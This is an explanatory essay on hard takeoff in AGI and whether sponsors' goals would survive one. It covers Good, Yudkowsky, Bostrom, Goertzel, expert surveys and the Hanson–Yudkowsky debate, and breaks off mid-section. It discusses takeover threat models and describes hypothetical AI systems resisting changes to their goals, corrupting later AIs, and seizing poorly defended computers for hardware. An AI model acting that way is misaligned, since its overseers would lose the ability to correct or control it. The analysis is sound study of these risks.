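# Hard takeoff in artificial general intelligence, and whether its sponsors' goals would matter

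## What a hard takeoff is and what is claimed about sponsors' goals

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months. In most accounts of how it could happen, AI systems do AI research, and each system helps build a better one that does the research faster. Nobody has observed such a rise, but AI already does part of the work of building AI. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists cases in which AI systems found better algorithms for training neural networks, helped write the code of new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them.

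The sponsor of an AI system is whoever pays for it, such as an investor, a donor, a parent company or a government. The developer is the organisation that builds and trains it. Some writers argue that once a hard takeoff begins, the sponsor's goals stop affecting what happens, because the system will pursue its own goals. Others argue that the sponsor's goals would matter more than ever, because one sponsor might own a machine that could carry them out against any opposition.

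### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Definitions differ in detail. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026) define it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of definition can change forecasts by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A takeoff is the passage from AGI to superintelligence, so its length depends on how AGI is defined.

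The mechanism usually proposed for a hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term for any process in which AI systems help to improve AI, not just for a program that edits itself. People may still do nearly all of the work, or none of it, and progress may run away or speed up briefly and then fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is the case in which the feedback is strong enough that progress keeps speeding up. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff may also be possible without recursive self-improvement. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for a hard takeoff) argues that some future kind of AI, unlike today's language models, might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. A small human team could do that much research without the AI's help. The essay acknowledges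 that this belief is unusual.

The simplest measure of a takeoff's speed is calendar time. The *AI takeoff* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of this debate, says a soft takeoff lasts years or decades and a hard one minutes, days or months. According to AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff would therefore be hard by the wiki's definition but only moderate by Bostrom's.

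Other writers focus on whether ability rises smoothly or sharply. In a smooth takeoff, systems of every intermediate ability appear and people put them to use; in a sharp one, ability jumps. Raemon argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time, because AI at each stage speeds up work on the next, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Many people have nonetheless treated "smooth" as another word for "slow".

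In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is nearer to the recent pace, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be a sharp break from economic history.

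The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that the economic test can also classify a takeoff in a way that the technology would not suggest. Suppose AI makes up a thousandth of the world economy and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World output rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third, and more than quintuples in the fourth. No complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. Yet the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout, and anyone watching it closely would have seen the change coming for years.

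Each of these measures matters differently to the question about sponsors. Calendar time affects how long people have to react. Smoothness affects whether weaker systems give warning of what stronger ones will do. The economic test concerns the state of the world when the first superintelligence arrives. Christiano expects that weaker AI systems will already have radically transformed that world. If he is right, the sponsor of the most advanced system would probably face rivals and governments with powerful AI of their own.

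### Good's argument and the seed AI

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities.
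2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Ord points out that Good left the repetition in the last step implicit. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had sketched a route to the first such machine. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He estimated that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978.

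The argument has two gaps. One is the step from human-level to superhuman intelligence. J. S. Hall, once president of the Foresight Institute, grants that people may in time build a machine equal to a human, and that this machine could then build its own equal. It does not follow that either of them can improve itself without limit. Good avoids the difficulty by starting with a machine that is already superior, but a takeoff starts at AGI, so people or machines must still get from there to superintelligence. In the 1965 paper, Good guessed it was "fairly probable" that twice the money spent on a human-level machine would buy an ultraintelligent one.

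The other gap in Good's argument concerns speed. Even if every machine builds a better one, the gains might shrink. If the first improvement adds one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter and so on, the total gain never reaches two. Each round also takes time. Good gave no figures for the size of the gains or the length of the rounds, and later writers tried to supply them with growth equations. His argument makes an explosion conceivable but doesn't establish whether it would take days or decades.

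Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him usually leave out that condition, but James Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good did not assume that the machine's builders would know how to control it. He also opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of such a machine. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Good thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

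Good's explosion starts above the human level, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed starting below it. Yudkowsky (1999), in a mailing-list message with the subject line *Re: AI*, says that he invented the term "seed AI" and defines it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it exhausted the available hardware or became able to create new infrastructure through nanotechnology. In human science, knowledge also makes further knowledge easier to find, but the brains that do the science stay much the same, whereas a seed AI would improve the intelligence that does the work.

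A seed AI might begin with very little intelligence, so LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry identifies "adequate starting conditions", which are what a sponsor pays for, as the key to a successful takeoff.

In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he was not worried about a seed AI turning against humanity. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he later wrote with Salamon and other colleagues, restates Good's argument on behalf of an institute that aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky still expected an explosion but had changed his mind about its dangers, so believing in a fast takeoff does not settle what the resulting system would do.

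### The argument about sponsors

The case that sponsors' goals would not matter has three premises:

1. **Speed.** Capability rises too fast for anyone to respond.
2. **Loss of control.** Sponsors and developers therefore lose the power to direct or stop the system.
3. **Wrong goals.** The system's own goals are not the ones they wanted.

The conclusion is that the sponsors' goals do not affect the outcome. Good came close to it in 1962. If America and Russia built the first two machines, Good wrote, the machines might hold a summit conference and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. It is hard to see what would remain of either government's reasons for paying. (In the same chapter he wanted one machine under the control of the United Nations, which supposes that somebody can control it.)

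Ord gives several reasons to take the speed premise seriously. Recursive self-improvement may accelerate AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand and respond. Larger jumps between successive models would also deny people the chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do.

Loss of control does not follow from speed alone, despite the "therefore". The LessWrong Wiki entry partly obscures this by describing a hard takeoff as an AGI's rapid ascent "without human control". A developer might have arranged beforehand for a pause at certain levels of capability, or for a cap on how much capability may rise in a month. Both are on Ord's list of possible restrictions, and they might or might not hold. Control can also fail slowly, for example through the competition between countries that Good, in 1998, expected to defeat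 any attempt at restraint.

Suppose that speed and loss of control both hold, but the system pursues what its sponsor wanted. Nobody could then redirect it, including the sponsor's rivals, the courts, and the sponsor itself if it had second thoughts. The takeoff would have magnified the sponsor's goals, so the conclusion that those goals don't matter would be false. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Who wins depends on the wrong-goals premise. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview, writes that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligences will gain unheard-of economic and military advantages. She then reports her guest's view that the default result is an AI takeover, because such an AI could pursue its goals better without people.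 The builder keeps those advantages only if the system shares its goals.

AI researchers have long disagreed about which of these outcomes to fear. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) asked experts about the risks. Several worried more about AGI itself, while others worried more about misuse by the humans who controlled it.

A little notation shows how much weight the wrong-goals premise carries. Take two possible sponsors, A and B, and assume speed and loss of control. Let q be the probability that the system ends up with the goals its sponsor wanted. Let V(A) and V(B) be the value of the future if it pursues A's goals or B's, and V(M) the value if it pursues some other, mistaken goal. Then:

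- expected value with sponsor A = q × V(A) + (1 − q) × V(M)
- expected value with sponsor B = q × V(B) + (1 − q) × V(M)
- difference = q × (V(A) − V(B))

If q is zero, the choice of sponsor makes no difference. If q is 0.1, the choice still changes the expected outcome by a tenth of the gap between two futures, and a hard takeoff could make that gap enormous. The choice is therefore unimportant only if the system is nearly certain to end up with the wrong goals. The calculation also assumes that q is the same for both sponsors, which is doubtful if one is careful and the other is in a hurry.

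### Why a system might have the wrong goals

The third premise rests on two ideas that Bostrom named. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. A goal in this sense need not involve feeling or desire; Good observed in 1962 that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive. Skill at finding the means to an end does not determine the end, so a machine could outdo every living scientist and use its ability only to raise one company's share price.

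The thesis weakens the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what its makers should have asked for. But it only concerns which goals are possible, and those include the sponsor's own, whether generous or vicious. The wrong-goals premise needs a further claim, that the methods developers use to instil goals tend to produce goals they didn't intend. Only evidence about real training methods can support that claim.

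Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give an AI reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping the goal itself intact. For example, a system whose goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible has a reason to prevent engineers from changing that goal, because it would then deliver fewer parcels. According to an Alignment Forum entry, an AI improving itself would likewise not make a modification that it predicted would change its goal. A mistake in the original goal could therefore outlast every later improvement. Ord adds that a single unaligned AI, meaning one that does not pursue the goals its developer intended, might deliberately corrupt all later AIs.

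This reasoning applies equally to correct and mistaken goals. If developers got the sponsor's goals into the system before the takeoff, instrumental convergence would be a reason to expect them to last. It might also slow the takeoff. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Self-improvement avoids this problem only if the machine can tell that its goal will survive the change.

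### Three ways a sponsor's goals could matter

A sponsor's goals could shape the outcome through choices made before the takeoff, the values that training puts into the system, and control afterwards. Even if all three premises are true, they rule out only the influence of training and later control.

Before a takeoff, sponsors decide how much to spend, how soon they want results and how much testing they will pay for. They can also influence whether a developer hands its AI research over to AI. A sponsor who mainly wants to beat a rival will choose differently from one who mainly wants to avoid an accident, and the probability q may differ as a result. Even if a system shares none of its sponsor's goals, the sponsor's hurry may be the reason it exists and has defects. The premises show at most that the system would not pursue its sponsors' goals, so the conclusion that those goals "do not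 affect the outcome" is too strong.

Training is the most direct way to give a system particular goals. In 1962, Good imagined that people would raise a machine much as they raise a baby, through demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement, and later by talking to it. But the developer usually does the training, and may not want the same things as the sponsor. A developer could succeed completely in giving the system the developer's values and leave the sponsor with a machine that serves somebody else. The wrong-goals premise would then hold for the sponsor but not for the developer.

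Control afterwards means the power to give the system orders, change it or switch it off. The system need not share anyone's goals, as long as it obeys or cannot prevent interference. Under Good's proviso, even this depends partly on training, since he relied on a docile machine to explain how to control it. Control also depends on time. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, nobody would deploy the dangerous kind of AI, even inside the company that built it, before it could take over. The AI itself would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and its sponsor would have had no chance to practise controlling it. As *Redefining Fast Takeoff* summarises his view, Bostrom thought a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and solve the alignment problem.

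## The 2009 survey that asked whether it matters who builds AGI first

In March 2009, Ben Goertzel, Ted Goertzel and Seth Baum asked 21 AGI specialists how dangerous the first AGI would be, depending on who built it. Ben Goertzel was trying to build an AGI, Ted Goertzel is his father, and Baum studies catastrophic risks. They ran the survey at AGI-09, a conference in Washington DC for researchers who want to build general rather than specialised AI. Goertzel and colleagues published a summary in a magazine in 2010, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) gave the full results in a journal.

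### The question and the answers

The participants considered the first AGI able to pass the Turing test, which means holding a conversation well enough to seem human. They estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if this AGI came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company focused on profit. The military and the company might each both sponsor and develop the AGI, while an open-source project might have no single sponsor.

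Four experts put the chance above 60% whoever built the AGI. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders. The rest, 17 people if everyone answered, gave figures that varied with the builder and disagreed about which builder was the most dangerous.

If it makes no difference who builds the AGI, an expert's estimates of the danger from the open-source project, the military and the company should all be equal. About four in five of the experts gave estimates that differed, so on the face of it most of them thought the builder mattered.

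The four who gave high figures and the four who gave equal figures might not be the same people. An expert who answered 65%, 75% and 90% would be only in the high group, and one who answered 5% three times only in the equal group. Someone who believes that any AGI would escape its builders and pursue harmful goals of its own should give three figures that are both high and equal. At most four participants did so, and possibly none.

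The researchers also asked how funding of $100 billion a year would change when AI reached various milestones. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the predictions moved by only a few years, though a typo led some participants to consider $1 billion instead. Many experts thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several expected massive funding to slow the work because scholars would turn to making money and administration. Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were probably sincere, since the experts would have received the money. Most participants expected a sponsor's budget to have little effect on when AGI arrived, but expected the identity of the builder to affect how dangerous it was.

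### Why the test is weak

The survey had only 21 participants. Even if they were a random sample of everyone working on AGI, four out of 21 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 8% to 40% (a 95% confidence interval). Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and the others included research leaders, two corporate researchers and a software patent attorney. They were not a random sample, because all of them had chosen to attend a conference about building AGI. AI Impacts points out that such people are probably unusually optimistic about when it will arrive.

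The 2009 respondents may also have been unusually optimistic about AGI's effects. Ben Goertzel and the writer James Barrat surveyed people who had registered for the same conference in 2011, and about 85% of the 60 who replied expected AGI to benefit humankind, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. People who think AGI is very dangerous may be less likely to attend a conference on how to build it.

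The question about builders also left out takeoff speed. The participants estimated when AI would become superhuman, and they agreed that this would not happen before the other milestones. But nobody told them to assume, when they compared the three builders, that superintelligence would follow within months. The Turing test was also a poor starting point for a takeoff. When some participants asked what the test meant, the researchers encouraged them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one. An expert who thought a machine could pass by being good at conversation, without being able to do AI research, had no reason to think about a takeoff.

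Experts could give three equal figures for many reasons. One might have no idea and answer 50% each time. Another might think that AGI is harmless whoever builds it. A third might expect the technology to spread so quickly that being first would confer little power. This third expert would think the builder unimportant because the takeoff is slow, which is the opposite of the argument about sponsors.

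Unequal figures are just as hard to interpret, because builders differ in skill and caution as well as in their goals. Suppose all three want the same good outcome, and the chance of disaster is 10% if the system ends up with the goals its builder wanted and 90% if it doesn't. A careful builder who gives the system those goals half the time faces a 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50% chance of disaster. A hasty builder who succeeds one time in ten faces a 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 90% = 82% chance. The figures differ by 32 percentage points even though the builders' goals are identical. An expert could therefore think it is vital who builds AGI without thinking that the builders' goals differ in any way that matters.

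A better survey would ask for the three estimates twice, once assuming that superintelligence follows within months and once assuming that it takes decades. It would also ask experts to assume that all three builders are equally competent. If the estimates differed between builders in the slow case but were similar in the fast one, that would be evidence that experts think a hard takeoff makes the builder's goals irrelevant. The AGI-09 answers can't show this, but they are evidence against the idea that AGI specialists of the time generally thought the choice of builder was unimportant.

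### Statements that the builder would not matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that good intentions would not save a builder. His early writing was mostly about speed. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, reproduces the opening of Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky observed that computing speed doubles every two years and asked what would happen once AIs did the research. The first doubling after AI reaches human level would still take two years. The researchers would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point the formula gives infinite speed. Yudkowsky's figures put this in 2021, and he added that he would like to do it sooner.

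This calculation doesn't depend on who pays for the research or address what goals the machines would have. Yudkowsky later took up the question of goals in his work on "Friendly AI", his name for superintelligence that reliably acts in line with human values. In 2000 he led the founding of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Goertzel, who knew him at the time, had the impression that Yudkowsky hoped to work out how to make a friendly AGI before anyone else made an unfriendly one.

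According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky was increasingly struck by how hard it would be to define "friendly" clearly, and to make an AGI keep its friendly goals while it became superintelligent by means that people could not understand. Every builder faces both difficulties, so a charity that fails to solve them will end up with an unfriendly machine just as an army would, despite its better intentions.

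On this argument, the builder's intentions are not enough, but who the builder is can still matter. Yudkowsky's original plan depended on the right people building AGI first. Goertzel also attributes to him the view that it may well be best if a small elite group develops advanced AI in secret. That advice would be pointless if every builder would get the same result.

Yudkowsky's later view leaves much less room for a competent builder. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title rules out exceptions. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), they argue as follows:

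- Nothing stops machine intelligence from rising past the human level.
- Once a system can rewrite itself, the goals that its developers specified in training will not remain the goals that matter.
- Developers grow neural networks rather than designing them, so engineers can't inspect what a system plans to do.

In the prediction that everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI, "anyone" means anyone who builds it in roughly the way that companies build AI now. A sponsor who insisted on different methods, or who withheld funding until those methods existed, would still affect the outcome.

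The claim about rewriting seems to conflict with instrumental convergence, the idea that a system has a reason to protect its goals whenever it modifies itself. Both can be true if training failed to instill the specified goals properly, so that the system protects something else, or if the system cannot predict how changing its code will affect its goals. Otherwise, rewriting is no reason to expect the sponsor's goals to disappear.

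Noah Smith, an economics writer, gave a different reason why people would lose their say. In November 2026 he argued on his blog Noahpinion that if there is some level of capability at which an intelligence explosion starts, AI will reach it. Halving the rate of progress might move the date from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and Smith does not believe anyone could achieve one. Once the explosion began, human alignment research would immediately fall behind. Even if the understanding of alignment leapt forward just as suddenly, the superintelligence would be making that leap, so the machine, in Smith's words, "decides on its alignment for itself".

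Smith's argument is about people in general, including sponsors. It supports the premises about speed and loss of control better than the one about wrong goals. A system that chooses its own alignment can at first base that choice only on the goals it already has. Those goals come from decisions people made before the explosion, and if they are its sponsor's goals, the system might well keep them. Smith also doesn't predict an explosion. He doubts that arguing about one is useful, partly because steady progress would make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years anyway.

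### Goertzel's disagreement

Ben Goertzel agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about much of the speed premise. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a "Singularity", when technology would transform the world, in 2045. Goertzel expected the gap to be significantly shorter than those 16 years and, like Bostrom, thought years were more likely than decades. This is not necessarily a hard takeoff, but it is fast enough that the disagreement is mainly about something other than speed.

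Goertzel's main complaint is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that a terrible outcome is possible and then write as if they had shown it is likely. He summarises Bostrom as holding that superintelligence will very probably be disastrous unless developers meet extremely particular conditions. If so, even a 1% chance that human-level AGI is near would be a serious risk. Goertzel grants that the arguments have some logical foundation but thinks their advocates overstate them.

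Goertzel's objection matters a great deal to the argument about sponsors, which works only if q, the probability that a system ends up with its sponsor's goals, is close to zero. Showing that a superintelligence could have the wrong goals establishes only that q is less than one. The objection puts the burden of proof on those who say that failure is nearly certain, though it doesn't show that q is high.

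Goertzel also thinks that Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture AI as a reward-maximiser, a system that does whatever scores highest under some fixed rule. If the rule is foolish, such a system might cover the universe with paperclips. Goertzel regards this as a problem with reward maximisation rather than with AI in general. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind organises itself and outgrows its earlier form through close interaction with a changing environment.

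Goertzel's picture makes the future look less dangerous, but it doesn't obviously make a sponsor's goals more likely to last, because a mind that outgrows its earlier form might outgrow those goals too. He and Yudkowsky could agree that the goals would fade and disagree about whether that would be a catastrophe.

Developers have also kept training systems with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes on Noahpinion, expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more reinforcement learning environments than exist now. But rewarding a system during training does not necessarily make it care only about reward, so the continued use of rewards does not show that Goertzel was wrong.

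An outsider cannot settle the dispute by deferring to the experts. Baum et al. (2017) used the disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel as a case study for this reason. Both men had long research records on superintelligence and cared about its effects on society, yet they disagreed about core arguments.

### What researchers expect of an intelligence explosion

Later surveys covered many more people than the 21 at AGI-09, and some included direct questions about takeoff speed. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. The experts put the chance that this would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. A range of up to 30 years includes both hard takeoffs and quite slow ones.

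The most specific questions come from surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016 among researchers who publish in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 round, with 738 participants, and the 2023 round, with 2,778. Most questions went to only some of the participants. Both rounds asked about the period after "high-level machine intelligence", which the paper defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

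One question presented an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median answer in both years, as in 2016, was that the argument had an "even chance" (41–60%) of being broadly correct.

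Two other questions asked how likely certain developments would be at fixed times after high-level machine intelligence. The median answers in 2022 and 2023 were:

| Development | 2 years after | 30 years after |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

These medians also match those of 2016, except that the 60% figure was 50% that year. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought one quite possible.

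The 10% in the table is the closest figure to a forecast of a hard takeoff, but it is probably too high. A takeoff within months is also a takeoff within two years, so it cannot be more probable. High-level machine intelligence is also a more demanding standard than AGI, since the machines must outdo people at every task, so the rise from AGI to superintelligence should take at least as long as the rise from high-level machine intelligence that the researchers were asked about. If the researchers answered consistently, their median probability of a hard takeoff was no more than 10%.

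It is unclear how far to trust that number. In the 2023 round, respondents also forecast that the full automation of labour would come almost 70 years after machines that outperform people at every task. A group whose answers shift by decades with the wording may not have a settled view on what happens two years after such machines arrive.

The next round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved to 2042. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power had risen from 5% to 10%. The risk question does not separate harm a sponsor wanted from harm nobody wanted.

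Only 10% of the people invited to the 2024 round replied. The sample also probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. An interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), partly fills this gap, since its 25 interviewees came from leading companies as well as universities. They too were divided over whether an intelligence explosion was possible and when it might come.

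The news site Cybernews ran an even more recent poll, of 103 AI researchers, from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and a further 33% found it somewhat plausible. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the poll was small and was run by a news site rather than a research institute. Most respondents thought the major risks lay in how people might use AI and in the effects of its spread through society. People who fear misuse are assuming that AI will, at least to some extent, do what those in charge of it want.

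## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the arguments that followed it

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued, on a blog they shared, about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. The posts and some of the comments appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both men expected enormous change, and Hanson forecast that the world economy would double about once a month after the next great innovation. They disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. Where it happens largely determines how many sponsors' goals could matter.

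### The 2008 debate

Hanson began with a hypothetical company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good for improving one another. It asks a venture capitalist for money. It plans to keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can expand suddenly and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, so Hanson asked what would convince the investor that the chance was even that large. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

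Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need an innovation comparable to the appearance of animal or human brains. He also said he would be suspicious if the company talked about return on investment, since people who believed in such a plan would not think in those terms.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team had a head start on one of the most powerful inventions of the century and a plan to use its tools to improve its tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

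Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools never improved the brains of the people using them. He described intelligence as a search for rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Natural selection searches this way, but the animals it produces have rarely changed how it works (sex was an exception). A seed AI could improve its own search process, so past growth would be a poor guide to its future growth.

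Yudkowsky put this into symbols in *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts from the debate. If a fixed intelligence works on a problem, its output y might grow steadily with time t, so that y = m × t. If the output goes back into the intelligence, y grows in proportion to its current size, so that dy/dt = m × y, the equation for compound interest. He argued that a chain of such feedbacks should either die out or explode. A gentle takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a target he compared to a keyhole. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he granted that most self-improving systems get stuck, which is why a compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) doesn't explode when it optimises itself.

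A commenter raised the good objection that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. Suppose growth is slightly stronger than compound interest, with dy/dt = 0.03 × y^1.1 per year and y starting at 1. Then y reaches infinity, but only after 1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.03) ≈ 333 years. A hard takeoff therefore requires a large m as well as missing the keyhole.

Yudkowsky expected a large m partly because an AI can acquire hardware quickly. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to finish its planned improvements. If it took over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rented more, it might have 10,000 times the computing power and work perhaps ten times as fast. Each later improvement would also run on the larger system. A successful AI might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas hominid brains took about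 five million years to grow fivefold.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory, while his own view drew on economists' long-established understanding of innovation. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* quotes his historical argument that growth had jumped perhaps four times, with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The same essay criticizes "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the set of past cases that suits it. History can't settle whether a self-improving AI should be compared to the invention of farming or the evolution of the brain.

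Hanson's economic argument depends less on the choice of historical comparison. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) quotes his recollection that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. The essay also reports J. S. Hall's point that an AI trying to overtake the world on its own would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, and would do better to specialise and sell its services. An AI that specialised would depend on customers and suppliers, who would share in its gains.

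### What each view implies for sponsors

Yudkowsky thought one system could become powerful enough to decide the future, so the outcome would depend on its goals. He corrected Hanson for treating domination and unfriendliness as the same thing, when a mind more powerful than all others could still be benevolent. A sponsor could therefore matter enormously by choosing the right developers, provided those developers knew how to give the system the intended goals. Hanson thought many sponsors would have powerful AI and would have to trade with, copy and restrain one another, so each sponsor's goals would have some influence but none would decide everything.

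Hanson listed conditions that make one competitor's lead over the others larger or smaller. Leads grow when earlier wins make later ones easier, when a few crucial design choices determine quality, or when the first competitor to arrive can easily seize and defend a resource. They shrink when information leaks, competitors share standards or need one another's products, or the law limits how much one firm may win. Firms that own large shares in each other may also mind less if a rival succeeds.

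Yudkowsky accepted the list and added that competitors are more likely to share information if they share values and don't see themselves as racing for a single prize. Sponsors control some of these conditions. An investor who holds stakes in several developers and lets them publish makes Hanson's scenario a little more likely, while one who pays for secrecy and a race makes Yudkowsky's more likely. The sponsors' goals would therefore affect the outcome by shaping the industry, even if no AI adopted them.

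### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the dispute into a question about returns on investment. He asked how much additional mental work an AI would gain by putting mental work into better algorithms, faster computers or more computers.

He illustrated the question with the first self-sustaining human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. With the same k but no late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore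 depends on how long each return takes to arrive as well as how large it is.

Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI:

- If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. Suppose w units of work yield only log(w) units of improvement. A million units then yield about 14 (using natural logarithms), and adding those 14 to the original million makes almost no difference to the next yield.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and no single system contributes more than a tiny share of progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
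- If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, one AI races ahead. It rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power, so it needn't wait for anyone to build a chip factory. Later it designs molecular machinery and orders the first parts from laboratories by email.

Yudkowsky again cited evolution as evidence that returns could be high, since it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. But evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, and its progress over millions of years is weak evidence of how hard the hundredth software improvement would be. He admitted that nobody understood AI well enough to calculate k as Fermi had.

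### Bostrom's equation and the decisive lead

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) modelled the speed of a takeoff, meaning the rate at which a system's intelligence grows, as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that people and machines apply to improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

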